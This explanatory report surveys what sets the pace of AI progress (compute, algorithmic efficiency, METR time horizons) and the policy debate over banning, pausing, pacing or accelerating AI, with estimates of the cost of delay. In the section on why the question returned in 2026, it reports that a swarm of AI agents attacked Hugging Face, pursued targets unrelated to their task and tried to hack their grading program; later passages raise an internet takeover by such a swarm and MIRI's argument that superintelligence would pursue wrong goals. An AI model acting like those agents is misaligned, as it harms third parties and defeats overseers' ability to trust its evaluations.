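# Should Advanced AI Be Developed Faster or Slower, and How Fast Can It Go? The Arguments and the Physical Limits

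## What sets the pace of AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Its abilities have grown quickly since the early 2010s, and people now disagree about whether companies and governments should speed up development of its most advanced forms, leave it alone, slow it or stop it. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and later superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds them. Some think this poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Others think every year of delay holds back cures and wealth. Whatever anyone decides, chips, electricity and signal delays limit how fast AI can improve, and a policy that aims to change the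 pace has to act on something that sets it.

### Training, inference and computing power

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, software has it predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a further stage, called post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. Running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question, is called inference.

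Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding, so engineers measure them in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, counts as two FLOP. At inference, a standard network performs about one MAC, or two FLOP, per parameter for each token. Training also has to calculate corrections to the parameters, which takes about twice as many additional FLOP, bringing the total to roughly six per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a total known as its training compute.

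Analysts count computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the arithmetic common in training. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 190 years for the job. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth limits how many bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and latency, the delay before a signal or an operation completes, adds to the wait. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 17 days.

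The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that more compute has brought more capability because it allows larger models to be trained on larger datasets. A larger network can store more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to find. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, by a broadly similar proportion with each tenfold increase, and performance on useful tasks tends to improve too. This relationship is empirical, and nobody has a theory that predicts how much compute a particular ability will take. The regularity explains why people in the field talk about growth in multiples or orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and why companies have been willing to pay for the next increase in advance.

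Progress also depends on the compute used at inference, when a model is answering questions. Since September 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one capability index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

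### The factors behind the growth

The dashboard, which Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, gives current rates for most of the physical inputs but not for algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a given capability needs. The most useful recent figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), in which Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and adds a best guess. The guess is Ho's own view, not the organisation's.

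| Quantity | Current rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | 0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× a year since 2024 | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× a year since 2023 | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | about 2.1 years | – | Epoch AI |
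| Algorithmic efficiency | about 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | Ho |

Training compute is approximately the money spent on training multiplied by price-performance, the computing speed that each dollar spent on chips buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, grow 3.5× a year. Price-performance grows 1.49× a year, and multiplying the two gives 5.2×, close to the observed fivefold growth in training compute. In orders of magnitude, better chips supply about 0.17 of the yearly 0.70, roughly a quarter, and spending supplies most of the rest. This split is rough because the price-performance trend starts three years later than the training compute trend and has moved in jumps. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

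Training compute now doubles every 5.2 months, mostly because budgets are growing. If chips stopped getting cheaper per unit of speed but budgets kept growing as they have, compute would still rise 3.5× a year. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would double every 1.7 years.

The same growth can also be split into physical factors. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to large training runs from 2018 on and found that the speed of each chip grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69×, and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth, the number of chips for about two-fifths, and run length for a third. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so they fall under "spending" in the financial split.

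The length of training runs is the factor closest to its limit. If a run takes too long, the developer would have done better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in training compute either slows or has to come from more chips.

The supply of chips and data centres also limits the pace. The largest training runs have grown 5× a year, while the capacity of newly sold chips has grown 2.5×. Runs can keep outgrowing chip supply only by lasting longer or using a growing share of all existing chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. A sudden increase in spending would not change much at once either, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A company that commissions one in December 2026 can expect to switch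 it on around the start of 2029.

### Better methods

Suppose a new training recipe reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP a level of capability for which the old recipe needed 10²⁵. A developer can save nine-tenths of the arithmetic, or do as much of it as before and get a model that would otherwise have needed ten times the compute. Researchers capture this in the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

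On Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 50× a year, with 5× coming from more computing power and 10× from better methods. Better methods would then account for well over half of the 1.7 orders of magnitude of annual growth, and better chips for only about a tenth. But Ho's interval allows a total anywhere from 10× to 250×.

Other estimates fall within that range but don't narrow it much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated 2× to 6× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models at the frontier of algorithmic quality and arrives at about 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Ho also makes a simple comparison between two OpenAI models that took the same amount of compute to train. The small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, released in 2020. This difference implies 2× to 5× a year.

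The estimates vary because companies seldom publish their training compute, and because capability tests stop being useful before they can show a long trend. Statistical assumptions also introduce errors. An earlier paper by Ho assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, objected that this assumption alone could make the estimated growth rate wrong by a factor of up to nine, and Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating.

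GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improves 10× a year, the later model should use compute about a million times more efficiently. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks the rest comes from better data and from distillation, which means training small models on the output of large ones. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent model's performance for about 3% of the training compute.

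The other is that some inventions help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training older and newer kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the results are extrapolated to the 10²³ FLOP of a large run in 2023, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000-fold, and the step from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the remainder comes from one change in how developers balance model size against data. The extrapolation is bold because it reaches five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

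The two explanations have opposite implications for anyone who wants to alter the pace. If most gains appear only as training runs grow, then a limit on training compute also holds back algorithmic efficiency, and it is wrong to treat compute and efficiency as independent factors that multiply. If most gains come from better data, they would continue under such a limit and add to a compute overhang, the unused computing power and know-how that build up while training is restricted and allow a sudden jump afterwards. Ho notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in frontier-sized models. It is therefore also uncertain whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better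 AI systems, could bring a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without more chips.

### Measuring capability

Effective compute is an input. The most common measure of output in arguments about pace is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.). The time horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

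METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks, and for most of them takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. For each model METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the AI works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third,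 always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Growth has sped up. In January METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024.

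Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

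A larger doubt is that METR's older tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can check. The November update added work that calls for judgment, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real research work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations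 predicted. The 27-hour figure is therefore a fair description of what AI can do when success is easy to check, but it is much less informative about ordinary work in an office or a laboratory.

### Capability, deployment and social effects

The pace of capability is how fast the best models gain new abilities. Deployment is the spread of those models into actual work, which happens at a different pace. According to METR, even an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI take over all jobs, because METR's test tasks resemble the work of a newcomer without background knowledge, they come mainly from software, and most real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by 5× to 10× a year, so an ability that only a few can afford at first soon becomes cheap.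 Deployment also needs chips for inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6×.

Social effects, such as changes in employment, health, law or security, usually come even later. A model might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years. Some effects, however, need hardly any deployment. A single user might cause great harm with a model that can break into computer networks, and a company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company sees it.

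People who say "slow down" may therefore want different things. Someone who fears a catastrophe from very capable systems wants to slow capability. They may ask for a pause, which stops the development of more capable models for a time, or for pacing, which limits its speed without stopping it. A limit on training compute would serve that purpose, but it would do little for a translator whose employer is already adopting last year's model. The translator's complaint is about deployment, and rules on where and how employers may use AI would address it without restricting which models laboratories train.

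## Who wants AI to go faster or slower, and what do they propose?

Proposals about the pace of AI range from an international ban on superintelligence to removing almost every restraint on building it. The argument became public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Elon Musk.

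No lab paused, and Musk started his own AI company within months. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't commit anyone to slowing down. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

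### Why the question returned in 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown now. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense", because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He argues that researchers would have had little to study during a pause then, but have plenty to study in today's models.

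The essay appeared on September 12. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei within hours. *AI's Brake War* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

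Later that month, world leaders spoke about the pace of AI development at the United Nations, and a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the speeches but asked for practical measures. The institute's *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement.

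Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28, 64% said AI development in the United States was too fast, 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

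Wording affects such results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. When Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, 52% answered "more concerned than excited", 9% answered the reverse, and 37% chose the middle option. Neither Pew, which asked about deployment, nor AP-NORC, which asked about development, asked what people would give up for a slower pace, so the majority for "too fast" is weak evidence of support for any particular ban or pause.

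### A ban until safety is shown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s, want governments to forbid anyone from building it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, argues that AI ability will not level off at the human level, and that systems well above that level will very probably pursue goals. It argues that these goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers cannot reliably choose them, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to kill everyone. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

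On this view, a company's being more careful than its rivals does not help much, because nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely at any speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest making it illegal to keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside international monitoring.

A milder version of the ban has far more supporters. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures, and its list of early signers includes eight Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The preamble mentions lost jobs, lost liberties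 and national security as well as extinction, so signers don't have to expect extinction to support the ban.

The Statement does not define when ordinary AI development becomes superintelligence development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), judged that any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years. That view is harder to maintain now that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, the ban would soon have to restrict the everyday work of frontier laboratories.

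### A negotiated slowdown, and pacing

Supporters of a pause or a negotiated slowdown believe that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and that more time would help. They need not believe that current methods will almost certainly lead to disaster. One such campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, has as its public face well-known video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Its supporters sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. They emphasize agreements between countries because they believe competing companies will not hold themselves back.

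People inside those companies partly agree. In July 2026 their employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warn that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain how so many people with different views could sign. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added that "a bad implementation can make things worse" and that the effort would work only if it were international.

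RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, takes a similar position on national strategy. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends spending money now to keep options open, for instance on technology to verify possible agreements, because nobody yet knows which policy will work best.

Amodei goes further and asks for an actual slowdown, though companies would keep training models and progress "will still seem fast". They would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with evaluators working inside the companies, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

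Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that pacing should not become a pause, which would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and Amodei thinks AI can be built safely. MIRI's researchers disagree that it can be built safely, at least with present methods, and this disagreement is the main difference between the case for pacing and the case for a ban.

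### Defensive technology first

Others want to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued since the early 2000s for differential technological development, or holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a programme on this idea and called it d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants more money and talent to go into tools such as better vaccines, air filtering that makes pandemics less likely, and software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws.

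Buterin disagrees with the supporters of pacing because he fears concentrated power as well as AI itself. A body strong enough to control the speed of AI everywhere could become dangerous. Defensive tools need no such body and help even without an agreement. He does not rule out a slowdown, however. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

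Many defensive abilities can also be used to attack, which makes d/acc difficult. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the July letter, notes that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Defenders need the same skill to find and repair those flaws. Who benefits depends on who gets the model first and how quickly users install the repairs, so a d/acc programme needs some control over access and timing after all. This is much less of a problem for vaccines and air filters.

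### Reforming institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both AI companies and their fiercest critics pay too much attention to what models can do. They accept that AI is transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will.

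Narayanan and Kapoor first developed this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption can take decades, as it did with electricity. Even a finished product may fail in practice. They cite a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

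In medicine, sceptics of rapid change tend to cite only the length of clinical trials, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would also ask which parts of a trial regulators could safely shorten and whether computer simulation could replace some testing. They take the same approach to the dangers of AI, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Since they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they doubt that aligning models and limiting their spread can be enough. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself.

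*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a published reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if true, this is not evidence against its argument. A better reply is that some effects of AI need hardly any deployment, such as cyberattacks and the use of new models in AI companies' own research. Slow organisations therefore delay most of the benefits of AI but only some of its dangers. Amodei, for example, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet.

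Kapoor and colleagues have evidence on the part of this reply about research. In their first tests, AI agents wrote papers on open-ended research questions, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The result is evidence against the claim that AI can already run a research programme alone. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes human researchers faster, and faster researchers are enough to speed up AI development. The result also does not apply to cyberattacks, where success is easy to check. The argument about adoption is strongest for jobs and medicine. There it also weakens the case for going faster, because if the timing of a benefit depends on clinical trials and worker training, a better model will not bring it much sooner.

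### Acceleration

People who want AI to go faster agree on little else. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Drawing on thermodynamics, its founders argue that life and civilisation tend to capture and use ever more energy, and that AI continues this process. They consider attempts to direct the process centrally futile or harmful, and say they have no special attachment to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen is also enthusiastic about faster AI, but his goal is human welfare. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI would have prevented.

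Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize in 2025 with the aim of automating all work. He and his co-founders argue that economic incentives and physical constraints largely determine which technologies appear, citing the many inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. In their view, if full automation is coming anyway, the remaining choice is whether to hasten it, and they favour doing so because people alive now would benefit. This position assumes the risk is fairly small, since someone who thought automation was inevitable but expected it to be deadly would still want to delay it.

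President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because it might give China the advantage, and David Sacks, an adviser on AI, has argued for light regulation on similar grounds. This argument could hold even if the risks of AI were large, but it would be much weaker if China would stop too. The administration's actions have been less one-sided than its slogans. According to Amodei, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has called for evaluators inside AI companies.

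### Do the companies want protection from competitors?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", which means bending public rules to serve the industry they govern. The charge is plausible because a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. Limiting how fast every company may advance would help the leader stay ahead. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. Competitors who agree to hold back their products would also ordinarily risk breaking antitrust law, which is why The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls the proposed coordination a cartel. Trent writes that the word "frontier" works "like a moat". Amodei's September essay gives critics some support by promising developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

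Critics on the left want regulation but distrust the AI companies proposing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject rules but would not leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes in a companion post that the company was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who have power because the state can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily lack that power.

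Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily verify that, but they can verify that the company accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals and that Amodei wants governments to make them compulsory, which addresses part of Karpf's objection. Self-interest also explains the leading company's support better than the support of companies trying to catch up, which would lose from a rule that locked in the current ranking. All of them could still gain from rules that kept newcomers out. The companies' motives therefore cannot settle the matter, and it is more informative to check whether the rules exempt small developers and whether someone other than the companies can impose penalties.

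People also disagree about who should have that power. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) trusts neither governments nor companies with it, and proposes a citizens' assembly that is independent of both and represents humanity's diversity.

### The beliefs behind the positions

The table simplifies these positions. People who hold the same one differ on some points, and Amodei and Buterin each accept parts of the other's programme.

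| Position | Size of the risk | Speed of safety progress | Feasibility of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (Yudkowsky and Soares; in milder form, the Superintelligence Statement) | Extinction is the expected outcome with present methods; many signers of the Statement think it less likely | Far too slow; no known method would work | Difficult, but governments could enforce a treaty |
| Pause or negotiated slowdown (Team Human) | Serious, and growing with each generation of models | Slower than capability | Possible through international agreements |
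| Pacing (the July letter, Amodei) | Serious, but careful development can make it small | Useful now, and an extra year or two would help greatly | Possible among democracies, harder with authoritarian states |
| Defence first (Buterin) | Serious, from concentrated power as well as from AI | Depends on how much people invest in defence | Fragile, so defences should work without it |
| Institutional reform (Kapoor and colleagues) | Real, but society can manage it with many defences | Alignment is only one part; resilience lags most | Capable models will spread anyway; reform can start locally |
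| Acceleration (e/acc, Andreessen, Barnett, Sacks and Trump) | Smaller than the cost of delay or of losing to China | Good enough, or likely to improve as people build and use AI | Infeasible, because rivals would carry on, or undesirable in itself |

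## What does delay cost?

The most direct argument for developing AI faster is that people are dying whose deaths it might prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence could cure every disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Bostrom then calculates how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

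This argument suits a person-affecting view, under which the value of an outcome depends on the interests of people who exist now. Under an impersonal view, everyone who might ever exist also counts, so the lives of one generation are a small part of the total.

The figure of 62 million is an upper limit. Someone cured of cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart, so cures for separate diseases would postpone many deaths by only a few years. Preventing most deaths would take the rejuvenation that Bostrom describes. Ordinary medical progress is far slower. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years a year for decades, and at that pace a year's delay shortens each person's life by about five weeks. AI would have to speed up medical progress tenfold for a year's delay to shorten each life by a year.

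Clinical trials and slow adoption, which critics of the argument usually point to, reduce the harm from delay less than one might expect. Suppose a drug takes ten years to get from discovery to general use. If AI discovers it in 2030, patients get it in 2040. If a pause moves the discovery to 2031, they get it in 2041, so a year's worth of patients still miss out. The criticism is right when something other than AI determines when patients get new drugs. If hospitals can test only so many drugs at once and good candidates are already waiting, finding more saves hardly anyone. Shortening the trials, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, would then help more than a better model.

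A pause in frontier training would also leave existing models in use, so laboratories could keep searching for drugs with them while chips and methods improved. Progress might partly catch up after the pause, so a one-year pause could delay cures by less than a year.

### Growth and poverty

Delay costs income as well. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Clancy (2026) supposes that American income per head grows by 2.1% for one year instead of 2%, then returns to 2%. The extra 0.1% is worth $90 a year to each person. An average American, aged 40, has about 25 working years left, so the gain for 340 million people is $765 billion. Clancy also assumes that medicine advances 5% faster that year, which adds 1.8 days to each life. At $282,000 per year of life, the bottom of the US health department's range, those days are worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2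 trillion, and Clancy gets the same figure from a fuller model that includes discounting and population change.

Losing a year of ordinary progress would cost twenty times as much, about $25 trillion, or four-fifths of a year's American output. A year's delay to AI would cost roughly that if AI were about to double the pace of both economic growth and medical progress. It could cost more if AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, because starting a year late would then leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year. Stanford's business school reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that 10% annual growth would multiply incomes more than fiftyfold in 40 years. But AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* finds that sceptical forecasts describe a world barely different from today's, and on those forecasts a year's delay would cost very little.

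The loss would matter most to poor people, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to a power, γ (gamma). At γ = 1.5, a common estimate, a 1% raise adds about three times as much welfare for a person with a tenth of the income. But poor people might not get that raise. Clancy's calculations assume that everyone shares in progress, and the gains might spread less widely in an economy that no longer needs workers.

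Faster science can also bring dangerous inventions sooner. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) weighs science's gains in income and health against the chance that terrorists will soon be able to design deadly viruses. If the viruses only raise the death rate, the gains outweigh the harm as long as the increase stays below about 0.15% of the population a year, roughly 12 million people worldwide. Clancy relies on forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people, half forecasters with good records and half specialists, debated such risks. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than this threshold.

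The result is much less clear if the viruses could end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the other group's. With the specialists' figures, one version of the model implies that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Clancy sides with the lower forecasts and thinks faster science is very unlikely to be bad overall.

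### Dangers that already exist

If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already give humanity some chance of destroying itself each year, reaching a safer state sooner reduces the total risk. Aschenbrenner (2020) built a growth model on this idea, in which inventors work either on ordinary technology or on safety. A larger economy is more dangerous, but richer people want more safety, so risk first rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", and that faster growth would make this period more dangerous at first but also shorter. In the model, growth doesn't lead to safety if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

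A later version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts from the hazard rate δ, the chance per year of a catastrophe given survival so far. If δ depends only on the level of technology A, then

P(long-run survival) = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The integral adds up the hazard at every level of technology, weighted by the time spent there. Doubling the speed of progress, dA/dt, halves X because dA/dt is in the denominator. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 90% if passing through these levels takes a century and 95% if it takes 50 years.

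A temporary burst of growth lowers cumulative risk if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to be already on course to fall towards zero quickly enough. If X is infinite, a catastrophe happens eventually with or without the burst. A permanent speed-up can make X finite, and survival possible, if the hazard falls as technology advances but technology would otherwise advance too slowly. Stopping technological progress for good makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small yearly hazard adds up without limit.

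Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain the fall in risk by growing wealth. In their model, society consumes a fraction x of what it could and gives up the rest for safety, through spending or bans on risky technology. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises with technology, A, and falls as society gives up more consumption. Survival is possible only if β is larger than α, so that society can reduce the hazard without consuming less than before, by putting the gains from new technology into safety. Survival also requires γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. People are then willing to give up a growing share of what they could consume as they get richer. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly and X is infinite.

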